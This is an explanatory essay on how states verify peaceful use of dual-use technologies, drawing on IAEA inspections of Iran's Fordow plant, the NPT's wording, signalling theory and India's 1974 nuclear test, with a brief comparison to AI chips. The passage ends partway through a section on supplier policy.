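# Verifying Peaceful Use: Stated Purposes, Inspection and the Limits of Judging Intent in Technology Agreements

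## What is being verified when a programme is called peaceful?

Verification of peaceful use is how states check one another's compliance with an agreement to keep a dangerous technology out of weapons. The oldest large system covers nuclear energy and is run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna whose statute took effect in 1957. The IAEA has the awkward double job of promoting civilian nuclear technology and inspecting it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, and the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, ban those weapons, but only the first has an inspectorate, which is in The Hague. Researchers now ask whether states could verify an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) similarly. Verification is difficult in all these cases because "peaceful" describes how someone intends to use a technology, and inspectors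 can examine only the technology itself.

### The enrichment plant at Fordow

Fordow is an underground uranium enrichment plant near the Iranian city of Qom. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235, the variety of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium; most power reactors run on about 5 per cent, and bomb designers want more than 90. The usual tool is the gas centrifuge, a cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drift outwards. One centrifuge achieves very little, so operators connect many into chains called cascades.

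Reactor fuel and bomb material come from "precisely the same machines", as the Federation of American Scientists wrote in *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*. The main difference is how the operator pipes the machines together. The physicist Holdren writes in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, an explainer from May 2026, that about 2,900 modern centrifuges can keep one large power reactor in fuel, and that the same 2,900 could enrich enough uranium in a year for roughly 15 to 30 bombs.

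Iran changed its stated purpose for the Fordow enrichment plant twice in under two years, according to the dates in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), a report to the agency's governing board. In October 2009 Iran said the plant would enrich uranium to 5 per cent, in 16 cascades with about 3,000 centrifuges. In September 2010 it added research and development. By June 2011 the stated enrichment level was 20 per cent, the level that a small research reactor in Tehran uses. Eleven years later, Iran's nuclear agency announced that it was enriching to 60 per cent at Fordow, as Tasnim News Agency's *Iran Begins 60% Uranium Enrichment in Fordow* (2022) reported.

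All of those answers are stated purposes, meaning what a programme's owner says it is for. Inspectors had the first three in writing and could check the building against them. In October 2011 they found two cascades of 174 centrifuges each, with no power or cooling connected yet, and 64 more centrifuges in a third. The IAEA confirmed that Iran was building the plant according to its latest declaration. That is useful to know, but Iran had changed its declaration, and checking the building against it cannot establish which version, if any, explains why the building exists.

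A programme's capability goal is the technical ability it is working towards, whatever its owner says. Work towards that goal leaves physical traces. Iran's oldest centrifuges, the type it was installing at Fordow, each deliver at most about one separative work unit (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year on Holdren's figures, while a large power reactor needs around 146,000. Three thousand such machines would cover about 2 per cent of one reactor's demand. Fordow could not have fuelled a power station by itself, though it might still have been a pilot plant or a reserve site.

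More direct evidence about the capability goal came from documents, years after the first inspections. Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear papers in Tehran in early 2018. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, concluded from it that Iran had begun the plant as early as 2002 to make weapon-grade uranium. The institute's *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* rejects as false Iran's statement to the IAEA that construction started in 2007. The archive calls for some care because it reached the public through a government hostile to Iran. Even taken at face value, it shows only what Iran was working towards in the early 2000s. The project passed to Iran's civilian atomic energy organisation some time after 2003, and its capability goal could have changed as a result.

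Intent is what the owner plans to do with the programme. Holdren considers several explanations for Iran's overall enrichment effort. It might have been a way to keep open the option of building a weapon, insurance in case Russia stopped supplying fuel for Iran's one power reactor, or a first step towards making fuel at home. He thinks a combination is most likely. A government with motives like these may not have settled on a plan, and may change its mind after an election or a war. Inspectors can read a stated purpose and gather evidence about a capability goal, but they cannot observe intent. People have argued for decades about whether outsiders can infer it from the pattern of a programme.

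### Terms for what inspectors check and what they fear

Centrifuges are a dual-use technology, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. More ordinary equipment can be dual use too. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers restricted certain high-speed cameras because engineers can use them to study the kind of explosion that sets off a nuclear bomb. Iran could have these cameras only if they were approved for non-nuclear work and monitored.

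A declaration is a party's formal account of its materials, facilities or activities, which inspectors then check. In 2011 Iran's declarations covered 15 nuclear facilities and nine smaller locations in hospitals. Diversion means moving declared material or equipment from its declared use to a prohibited one. On 17 October 2011, Iran moved a large cylinder of low-enriched uranium from its main enrichment plant at Natanz to Fordow. The IAEA knew about the move in advance and had a seal on the cylinder. It would have been diversion if Iran had instead sent the cylinder to a secret workshop to enrich the uranium for a bomb.

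Undeclared activity is whatever a state should have declared but did not. The IAEA learned of Iran's 1999 and 2002 enrichment experiments, for example, only after outsiders had exposed the plant at Natanz, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp recount in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008). Fordow had been under construction, on and off, for years before the United States, Britain and France exposed it, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009). The IAEA's findings therefore distinguish between declared material and all material. Among states that had accepted its fuller access rules, it concluded for 2024 that *all* nuclear material had stayed in peaceful activities in 75 states, but in 61 others only that *declared* material had, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported. Both conclusions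 are about nuclear material, not a government's intentions.

A state can also get close to a weapon without diverting or hiding anything. A civilian programme can give a state the ability to make a weapon, whether or not the state wants it. This ability is called latency. In *"Peaceful" Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency*, which he updated after the 2015 deal, Carlson counted ten states without nuclear weapons that had shown they could enrich uranium or extract plutonium, the other bomb material, from spent fuel. Japan can do both. Carlson finds it simplistic to describe Japan as a screwdriver's turn away from a bomb, as commentators sometimes do, because it would also need a warhead and a missile and has a long-standing commitment against having either for that purpose. But he thinks the problem remains, because a later government could drop the commitment.

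Hedging is deliberate latency, in which a state keeps open the option of making a weapon at short notice. Carlson distinguishes the two partly by time. A state with only latent capability is some years from a weapon, while a hedging state could have one within weeks or at most a few years because it has also started work on weapon design or delivery systems. An example would be a government that enriches far more uranium than its reactors can use while it tests long-range missiles. However, the preparatory work is easy to hide, and Carlson concedes that the only visible sign may be an enrichment programme with no clear civilian justification.

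Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb after deciding to do so. It depends heavily on what material the state already has, because most of the enrichment work comes early. In a thousand atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. Ignoring the uranium-235 lost in the waste, the operator has to remove about 860 of the other atoms to reach 5 per cent, and only about 130 more to reach 93 per cent. The proper calculation, which Holdren works through, shows that a state that has made ordinary reactor fuel has already done 71 per cent of the enrichment work for a bomb.

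Carlson put Iran's breakout time at 12 months under the limits of the 2015 deal, and at as little as two days if Iran later built the very large plant that its officials had talked about. With only two days, even immediate detection by inspectors might be of little help, because governments could not agree on a response in time. Breakout time leaves out building the weapon itself, for which Holdren cites estimates of between a month and a year, and *Nuclear 101*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, doubts that any state seeking a bomb would plan around it. Nobody can give a public figure for Iran today. Holdren wrote that, after the American strikes of June 2025 and the war that began in February 2026, it is not publicly known how much enriched uranium Iran can still reach or how many centrifuges survive.

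### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and most of the terms for these members are in three of the treaty's eleven articles (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

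Under Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to manufacture or otherwise acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". Under Article III they accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, which means the IAEA checks their declarations through accounting, inspection and monitoring. In return, Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they comply with the bans. The five nuclear-weapon states promise in Article VI to negotiate towards disarmament. Any member, even one whose peaceful intent is sincere, may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

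Article II applies to nuclear explosives regardless of their purpose, so a member that built one to dig a canal would break the treaty just as surely as one that built it for a missile. The drafters took uses such as canal-digging seriously, and Article V provides for "peaceful applications of nuclear explosions", which non-nuclear-weapon states were to obtain from others instead of building their own explosives. Purpose matters a great deal for everything short of an explosive, but the treaty's text offers very little help in judging it.

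As Dalton and Hoffman (2017) pointed out in *Toward a Nuclear Firewall*, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define "nuclear weapon" or specify what evidence would show that a state is seeking one. It does not define "peaceful purposes" either. Some of this vagueness was deliberate. According to Jonas and Braunstein (2018), in *What's Intent Got to Do with It?*, the negotiators knew about enrichment and chose to leave it out of Article IV, which let states without nuclear weapons claim at home that they had a right to it while the nuclear powers denied this at home.

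Iran and others still hold that the treaty permits whatever it does not forbid, provided that inspectors have access. Carlson replies that "manufacture" in Article II must include preparing to manufacture, since otherwise a state would not violate the treaty until it had a finished bomb. This seems right as policy, but the drafting history weakens it as a reading of the text. Carlson himself notes that a 1965 Soviet draft would have banned states from preparing to make nuclear weapons, and the final version left those words out. It is therefore unclear whether an inspector who found a state hedging would have found a breach.

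The treaty also leaves a gap for military uses that do not involve an explosion. It bans explosives and requires safeguards on peaceful activities, but a submarine's reactor is neither an explosive nor, on most readings, peaceful. The treaty does not ban such a reactor, as Mayhew (2023) explains in *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*. The negotiators of the model safeguards agreement anticipated this and wrote a procedure for it in paragraph 14. A state tells the IAEA that it wants nuclear material for such a use, reports the quantity and composition, and states that it will not make explosives from it. Safeguards on that material then stop until it returns to civilian use. The IAEA is supposed to agree promptly. Its governing board need not approve, because several negotiators objected to letting any state block an arrangement just because it disliked the use.

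When Mayhew wrote, no state had ever invoked the Paragraph 14 procedure. According to Gilinsky and Sokolski (2020), Brazil may be among the first to do so, because it is developing a nuclear-powered submarine and expects the reactor to be exempt from inspection while the boat is operating. Paragraph 14 exempts material from inspection on the basis of a stated purpose, which is odd in a system that otherwise tries not to rely on anyone's word. Carlson lists highly enriched uranium "for future submarines" among the warning signs of a weapons programme.

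### The same question about computers

AI chips are dual use in much the same way as centrifuges. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Engineers often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve the model's output. For the largest models, this occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is running a trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. A chip's workload is whichever of these jobs it is doing.

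Training and inference overlap. In much current training, the model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that score well, so a large part of a training run is inference. An outsider who knows which of the two is running still doesn't know what the model is for, and a visitor to the data centre would see the same hardware whether it was being used to serve a hospital or plan a cyberattack.

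## Why does a statement of peaceful purpose prove so little?

A government that wants a bomb will usually describe its nuclear programme in the same words as one that wants electricity, because admitting its aim could bring sanctions or an attack. Evidence helps an outsider choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other, so a statement of peaceful purpose, which is almost equally likely under both, proves little.

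### The arithmetic of a weak clue

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

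Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an analyst sees a 10 per cent chance that a state has weapons aims, which gives prior odds of 1 to 9. The state then announces that its programme is peaceful. If 98 per cent of states with weapons aims would say this, and 100 per cent of other states would, the likelihood ratio is 0.98 and the posterior odds are 0.98 to 9. The announcement lowers the analyst's estimate only from 10 per cent to about 9.8 per cent.

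Repeating the statement hardly helps. Ten such statements would lower the figure only to 8.3 per cent, even if each counted as independent evidence. The real drop would be smaller, because a government that has decided to lie once will probably give the same answer the next nine times.

Now suppose inspectors find an enrichment plant that the state never declared. Assume they would find one in 40 per cent of states with weapons aims and in 2 per cent of other states, which might have hidden a plant from a neighbour's bombers or neglected to declare it. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the posterior odds are 20 to 9, and the probability that the state has weapons aims rises from 10 per cent to about 69 per cent. If the state then repeats that its purposes are peaceful, that probability falls by less than half a percentage point.

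A search that finds nothing is also some evidence of peaceful use. On the same assumptions, inspectors would find nothing for 60 per cent of weapons-seekers and 98 per cent of the rest, which lowers the probability of weapons-seeking from 10 per cent to 6.4 per cent. The reduction is modest because these inspectors miss more than half of weapons-seekers, but it is still much larger than the reduction from the statement.

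A refusal to make the statement would prove that whoever refused was seeking weapons, because in this example only weapons-seekers ever refuse. So it makes sense for governments to ask for a peaceful pledge, even though they learn very little from receiving one.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender can send it and later contradict it without penalty. A speech at the United Nations about a country's peaceful nuclear ambitions is a fair example. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013), a study of how governments judge their adversaries, gives the usual reason for ignoring such messages: actors with benign and malign intentions could send them equally easily.

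In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals, which an actor can send easily, from indices, which are too hard to fake or too closely tied to what the actor is, as the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* explains. In arms control, a promise to use a reactor only for electricity is a signal, while the reactor's connection to the grid is closer to an index. Satellite images from the early 2000s showed that North Korea's reactors had no power lines attached, and *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) cites this as a reason to doubt that they were for electricity. A state could put up a dummy power line, so the difference between a signal and an index is one of degree.

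A costly signal is informative because sending it would hurt a party with hostile aims more than a party with peaceful aims. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguished two ways in which leaders can make their messages costly. One is to sink costs, which means accepting a loss up front, whatever happens next. Fearon's example was mobilising troops, which shows resolve. An arms-control equivalent, meant to reassure, would be scrapping working missiles to get below a treaty ceiling, such as the 2,250 delivery vehicles that the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted in the SALT II treaty of 1979. Both a peaceful and an aggressive state would lose the missiles, but the aggressive state would lose something it had planned to use.

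Leaders can also tie their hands, which means exposing themselves to a penalty that applies only if they break their word. In Fearon's account the penalty is an audience cost, the punishment that a leader's own public inflicts for backing down. A president who campaigns for a test ban and then orders a test might lose the next election. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats creating commitments and sending costly signals as two of the main ways international bodies might influence states. A treaty without inspections does rather little of either, because a member that cheats may go unpunished.

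Suppose that 90 per cent of peaceful states would accept some burdensome restriction but only 30 per cent of weapons-seekers would. Accepting it would then lower a 10 per cent suspicion that a state seeks weapons to about 3.6 per cent. The restriction has to be burdensome enough to deter most weapons-seekers from accepting it. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* tested Fearon's two mechanisms and two others in experiments. It found that each could improve credibility when the costs were high, but only one, in which the sender can later reduce the cost, could also do so when the costs were low.

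*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) models a crisis in which a threatened state can stand firm or back down, but can also look for allies, build up its arms or strike first if it comes to see the other state as hostile. In this model, diplomatic statements can change what states believe about each other's intentions, even though making a statement does not in itself leave a state any worse off. The reason seems to be that a hostile statement invites a dangerous response, so a government would not make one lightly. A peaceful statement carries no such risk, so the model gives more reason to take threats seriously than to believe reassurances.

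### A sincere statement can still mislead

Even if outsiders could establish that a government's statement was sincere, they would know only what that government intended at the time, and an enrichment plant may run for decades.

A state's peaceful purpose can change when a new leader takes office or the current one reconsiders. If the chance of such a change were only 2 per cent a year (another illustrative figure), it would reach about 33 per cent over twenty years. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the usual models of costly signals leave this out. In these models, each state has a fixed "type", such as peaceful or aggressive, and the problem is how it can reveal that type to others. If a state's type can change, a signal that would otherwise be convincing can fail.

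Aims can also shift as power grows. A weak state may truthfully say that it has no hostile aims towards its neighbours, partly because it could not act on them. It has behaved well while bad behaviour would have been punished, so it is hard to know how well it will behave once it is strong. Patell and Guest raise this problem about a country with a large lead in AI, but it applies equally to a country about to acquire its first nuclear weapon.

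A government may also not have decided whether to build a weapon. When Sweden began its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s, its planners mainly wanted electricity, with plutonium production as a "side effect" that would make a weapon possible. Sweden seriously considered building one but, by the coding Miller uses, never took the major steps towards it. A Swedish minister who said in the 1950s that the programme was for electricity would have been telling the truth, but a foreign analyst who relied on the statement would have missed the most important fact, that the programme would also make a weapon possible.

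### Rosato's pessimism and his critics

Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, takes doubts like these much further. He argues that states cannot reliably judge a great power's intentions, meaning its plans to threaten or use force, from its domestic character or its behaviour.

*Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 policy brief, gives three reasons why states struggle to verify each other's peaceful intentions. They cannot know those intentions directly, because only a handful of people know a state's plans for war with a major rival, and those people can lie. A state's domestic character is also a poor guide. Historians with full access to the archives still argue about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or dominance, and a state that wants only security may decide to get it by destroying a rival. Finally, great powers seldom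 disarm enough to prove they are peaceful, and at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 they could not even agree on which weapons were defensive.

Rosato adds that peaceful states also have reasons to hide their plans, or to look more aggressive than they are, because this may deter an attacker. The worked example assumed that only 2 per cent of peaceful states had an undeclared plant. If more of them hid plants, say 10 per cent, finding one would raise the suspicion from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent instead of 69.

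He overstates some of his case when he says that the main security institutions, including the United Nations, have not required members to renounce force explicitly. The UN Charter requires members to refrain from the threat or use of force, although the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto any penalty against themselves.

*Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) is a reply to Rosato's article. Glaser and Kydd had both argued earlier that military policy can reveal motives. As Yarhi-Milo summarizes this work, a state that builds more weapons than its security seems to require gives others reason to think it wants to expand, and one that cuts its forces gives them some reassurance. Glaser also saw verified limits on offensive weapons as a sign of benign intent, if others can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

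Another reply is that several weak clues may together make a dependable one. Rosato discusses and rejects this in *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his later book. Combining clues works when they are independent. Three such clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 27, which would raise a 10 per cent suspicion to 75 per cent. But clues about a government are rarely independent. A state might sign a treaty, cut its defence budget and invite journalists to a reactor all because one official wants to improve its image. An analyst who multiplies those three clues together counts the same decision three times.

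Rosato argues persuasively that governments cannot be certain about one another's intentions, especially future ones. But evidence about intentions can still be useful, because governments rarely need certainty. Patell and Guest argue that a rival deciding whether to start a preventive war might hold back if it became only somewhat more confident in the other side. Rosato also focuses on whether great powers can trust each other in general, which is harder to answer than whether a particular stock of uranium is still where its owner said it was.

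### What leaders and intelligence services look at

The costly-signal theory describes how observers ought to reason, and Yarhi-Milo tested whether they do. She went through more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and American views of the Soviet Union during President Carter's term and President Reagan's second term. She asked whether observers looked at costly actions such as invasions and treaties, at military capabilities, or at whatever each observer's own beliefs and job had prepared them to notice.

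The last explanation fitted best. Political leaders relied heavily on personal impressions and on what they already believed. Reagan's view of Soviet intentions changed after he met Mikhail Gorbachev, whose concessions, which required real sacrifices, then made more sense to him. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw the same concessions and kept his view. Under Carter, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought the Soviet Union merely opportunistic and still thought so after it invaded Afghanistan, while the invasion shook Carter and led him to revise his view drastically. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues repeatedly cited Hitler's private assurances, which Hitler could easily have given whatever he intended.

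Intelligence services counted weapons. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated from the rate of German rearmament that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. American analysts sometimes used assumptions about Soviet intentions to predict Soviet forces, then inferred Soviet intentions from those predictions, so they counted their original assumptions twice.

Yarhi-Milo did not ask whether the observers were right, and all three of her cases involve a Western democracy judging an authoritarian rival. Her findings are still a problem for anyone who hopes to reassure an adversary with costly signals. Officials who received the same signal disagreed about whether it was informative at all, so in practice the likelihood ratio depends on who is interpreting the signal. Leaders also gave weight to statements that, according to signaling theory, they should have ignored.

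### Where the prior comes from

An analyst's prior suspicion matters at least as much as the evidence. The table applies the illustrative likelihood ratios from the worked example to three analysts who begin with different levels of suspicion about the same state.

| Evidence | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful statement | 1.0% | 9.8% | 49.5% |
| Search finds no undeclared plant | 0.6% | 6.4% | 38% |
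| Search finds an undeclared plant | 17% | 69% | 95% |

The same undeclared plant can leave one analyst fairly relaxed and another nearly certain that its purpose isn't peaceful, even if both calculate correctly. A dispute about what an inspection has shown may therefore come from what each side believed beforehand.

The historical record is one source for a prior probability that a state will start a weapons programme. Miller's data cover 1954 to 2000 and treat each country in each year as one observation. By his figures, about 15 new weapons programmes began in roughly 6,200 country-years, or about one in 400. Over twenty years that comes to just under 5 per cent for an average country, but the risk varies between countries. In one of Miller's models, states with a certain level of industrial capacity had about seven times the odds of starting a weapons programme as other states.

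Miller mainly asked whether having a nuclear energy programme should raise the initial estimate of how likely a country is to be pursuing nuclear weapons. Many people have assumed that it should, because an energy programme trains the scientists a weapons programme would need, can justify buying the equipment, and gives the government an innocent explanation for both. Miller counted a country as pursuing weapons if it had taken important steps towards them, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology with no other use.

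In a simple comparison, whether countries with nuclear energy programmes start weapons programmes more often depends on what counts as an energy programme. Countries with a working power reactor started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.17 per cent a year, against 0.25 per cent for those without one. When Miller also counted reactors under construction, the order reversed, with rates of 0.51 per cent for countries with an energy programme and 0.20 per cent for those without. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if there were no real effect.

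Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, so he ran nine regressions, some of which adjusted for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances. He found no effect distinguishable from zero in any of them, and the estimate was negative in seven. Energy programmes also did not clearly help states that pursued weapons to acquire them. Of the nine countries that pursued weapons with an energy programme, four acquired them, compared with three of the eight without one.

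Miller acknowledges that rare events give tests like these limited statistical power. The problem is severe, because the 0.17 per cent rate comes from a single case in 592 country-years, Argentina, and scholars dispute whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb. The data are evidence against energy programmes having a very large effect, but a moderate effect could easily go undetected. In the model that adjusted for wealth and industry, countries with reactors working or under construction had an estimated 40 per cent higher odds of starting a weapons programme.

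He thinks the link is weak because energy programmes attract attention and make a country vulnerable. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were pursuing weapons, he found that the weapons programme was underestimated 51.5 per cent of the time where there was no energy programme and 14.8 per cent of the time where there was one. Accuracy was not much better with an energy programme, because overestimates rose from 15.2 to 48.1 per cent. The United States also had sanctions on weapons-seekers with energy programmes in 29 per cent of country-years, against 8.9 per cent for those without. A government that knew this might prefer to build a small secret plant and not pursue civilian power.

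Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) is hard to reconcile with Miller's conclusion. It found that civilian nuclear assistance makes states more likely to pursue weapons and eventually to acquire them, even when it consists of training scientists or supplying a research or power reactor, and concluded that no such assistance is "proliferation-proof."

Fuhrmann and Miller disagree partly because they measured different things. Fuhrmann studied agreements between governments to cooperate on nuclear technology, and for a related study he assembled more than 2,000 of them from 1950 to 2000. Miller studied power reactors on which construction had at least begun. He notes that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a reactor. Nuclear knowledge may make a weapon more tempting, while a large power industry, with its foreign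 suppliers and inspectors, makes one riskier to pursue. Some of the states that sought agreements may also have already wanted the option of a bomb, in which case the assistance was partly a result of that interest. Neither study justifies treating a civilian programme as strong evidence of weapons aims or as proof of their absence.

### When a statement does help

A statement of purpose becomes useful when it is specific enough for an inspection to prove it false. "Our programme is peaceful" is consistent with almost anything an inspector could see. Iran's declaration that Fordow would hold 16 cascades and enrich uranium to 5 per cent ruled out a great deal, and inspectors could count the cascades. Faced with that kind of check, a government with something to hide must either declare it or risk exposure. A detailed declaration is not much better than a vague one if nobody verifies it.

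Outsiders can also learn from contradictions without knowing a government's intent. If a government gives two incompatible accounts of why it built a plant, at least one of them is false or out of date. Honest governments do change their plans, so a revised account of a plant's purpose is weaker evidence of deception than a false account of a past fact, such as its construction date.

A statement of peaceful purpose is more credible when a state would lose a lot by breaking it. Taiwan and South Korea both had weapons programmes in the 1970s and were starting to rely on nuclear power. At a meeting in 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials said that Taiwan had to accept American conditions on its nuclear work, because reactors would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Both countries gave up their weapons programmes by the end of the decade, although Miller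 stresses that they also feared losing American military protection and aid.

The penalty for breaking a pledge of peaceful use has to be one that other governments will impose. The United States put sanctions on India and Pakistan over their nuclear programmes in the late 1970s, then waived them when other strategic aims seemed more pressing. Both countries went on to acquire nuclear weapons.

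## When have governments been wrong about a programme's purpose?

Governments can misjudge a programme in two ways. They can accept a peaceful account of a programme that is working towards weapons (false reassurance), or wrongly conclude that a state has weapons or is building them (false alarm). Declassified files and official inquiries on India, the Soviet Union and Iraq document both errors. They also record what officials knew at the time, so it is often possible to find where their reasoning failed.

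### India's "peaceful" explosion of 1974

In April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid scheme. Nonpro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956) summarises the agreement, which allowed only peaceful uses. Abraham and Ramana, two historians of the Indian programme, quote the clause, which covered "the reactor and any products resulting from its use". Those products included plutonium. The United States supplied heavy water, which this type of reactor needs, on similar terms. In 1957 Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru promised that India would never, under any circumstances, use atomic energy for evil purposes. But in 1948 he had told India's Constituent Assembly that he did not know how to distinguish peaceful uses from military ones.

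Canada could check very little. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records that a Canadian diplomat showed an American official a confidential letter setting out the arrangements. India would keep the records and inspect itself. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but India would help write the report. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, even though, according to the letter, nobody could tell it apart from plutonium made in Indian fuel in the same reactor.

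The American replied that he thought the Canadians had no safeguards. The diplomat said off the record that he disagreed with the terms too. He said Canada had signed the 1956 agreement before anyone was stressing safeguards, and was too deeply involved to insist on them by the time the question came up. Canadian officials also feared that India would otherwise finish the reactor alone and fail, embarrassing Canada.

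Outsiders had warning that India was interested in nuclear explosives. In November 1964 Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri told parliament about developing nuclear devices to dig big tunnels. In 1968 Canada was "unsettled" to discover that India might be working on such a device, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that collects declassified files. In 1970 the United States told India that the technology for any nuclear explosive was indistinguishable from that for a weapon, and that using the reactor's plutonium in one would break the guarantee of peaceful use. According to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*, Indian officials answered that they did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but had wide scope to use the technology for any peaceful purpose. At about the same time India stopped releasing its plutonium production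 figures. Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau then warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device.

By 1972 Canadian and American officials knew that India had the plutonium for a nuclear device and could probably build one within a year, but they did not know whether it had decided to. *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (National Security Archive, 2011) shows how they tried to find out. James Lorne Gray, a senior Canadian nuclear official, had just visited India and knew Homi Sethna, the chairman of its Atomic Energy Commission. Gray thought there was "no chance" of a test while Sethna and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi were in office. An American science attaché suspected that Sethna had misled Gray. In June a Japanese diplomat told the Americans that India had decided to test and would do so in the Thar Desert. They discounted this because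 it was not his ministry's official view. In August American intelligence agencies jointly put the chance that India had decided to test at "roughly even".

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Thar Desert, using plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada. All India Radio announced that the explosion was "for peaceful purposes", and the State Department's *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* shows that the Indian foreign secretary described it the same way to an American diplomat that morning. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001) quotes Raja Ramanna, who had led the work on the device, telling the Press Trust of India in 1997 that it "was a bomb". It also dates Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's order to build the device to 7 September 1972.

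Two weeks after that tour, State Department officials told British colleagues that the odds of a decision were about even. American analysis and reporting on the subject then fell off for the 20 months before the test, almost exactly the period when India was preparing it. Four months before the explosion, the American embassy judged an early test less likely than in previous years, partly because of India's economic problems.

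An official American post-mortem in July 1974 criticised the "roughly even" estimate as waffling and said that the analysts' own evidence pointed to 60-40 in favour of a decision. This seems a little unfair, because a change from 50 to 60 per cent would hardly have altered anyone's policy, and in August 1972 Gandhi had not yet given her order. The post-mortem's other criticisms are more serious. John Pinajian, an American nuclear scientist stationed in India, became suspicious in 1973 because Indian officials kept him away from key people and laboratories, but intelligence officers did not follow this up. The officers also specifically requested satellite pictures but failed to ask photographic analysts to examine them.

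American, Canadian and British officials all reported during 1972 that they had seen no evidence that India had decided to conduct a test. The mistake was to infer from this that India had probably not decided to test. In January of that year, the State Department's own intelligence bureau had warned that India could probably hide its preparations, because the United States was devoting so little effort to looking for them. The lack of evidence was therefore little reason to think that no test was coming.

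A separate mistake dated from 1956, when Canada and the United States took "peaceful purposes" to exclude explosives and India took it to include them. On the day of the test, Schneider, the embassy's deputy chief, reviewed Indian officials' public statements. They had talked of studies under way, and a year earlier Gandhi had mentioned the "ecological and geological aspects of nuclear explosives". Schneider (1974) concluded in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, "We find no dissimulation here." Abraham and Ramana, however, argue that Indian leaders used the word "peaceful" to get around the conditions on the plutonium, and that Nehru would have regarded such an explosion as immoral. Both views may be right, since India could have announced its reading of the pledge while knowing that its suppliers rejected it.

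After the test, American analysts erred in the other direction, judging in August 1974 that India was "likely" to start a covert programme to produce a few weapons. According to the National Security Archive, India made no basic decision to produce weapons until the 1980s. *India's Nuclear Limbo as a Normative Challenge to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* describes 1974 to 1983 as a period of "nuclear inaction", which contradicted a common belief that any country able to make nuclear weapons would do so. In September 1974 India's foreign minister repeated at the United Nations that his country would not develop them (Reuters, 1974). His statement was roughly accurate for the next several years, though few people had reason to believe him by then.

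### How suppliers took purpose out of the question

India had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty's ban on nuclear explosives of every kind did not apply to it. Applying the ban requires establishing whether a device exists or has exploded, not its purpose, which inspectors cannot determine. Seismometers in other countries can help detect an explosion the size of India's.

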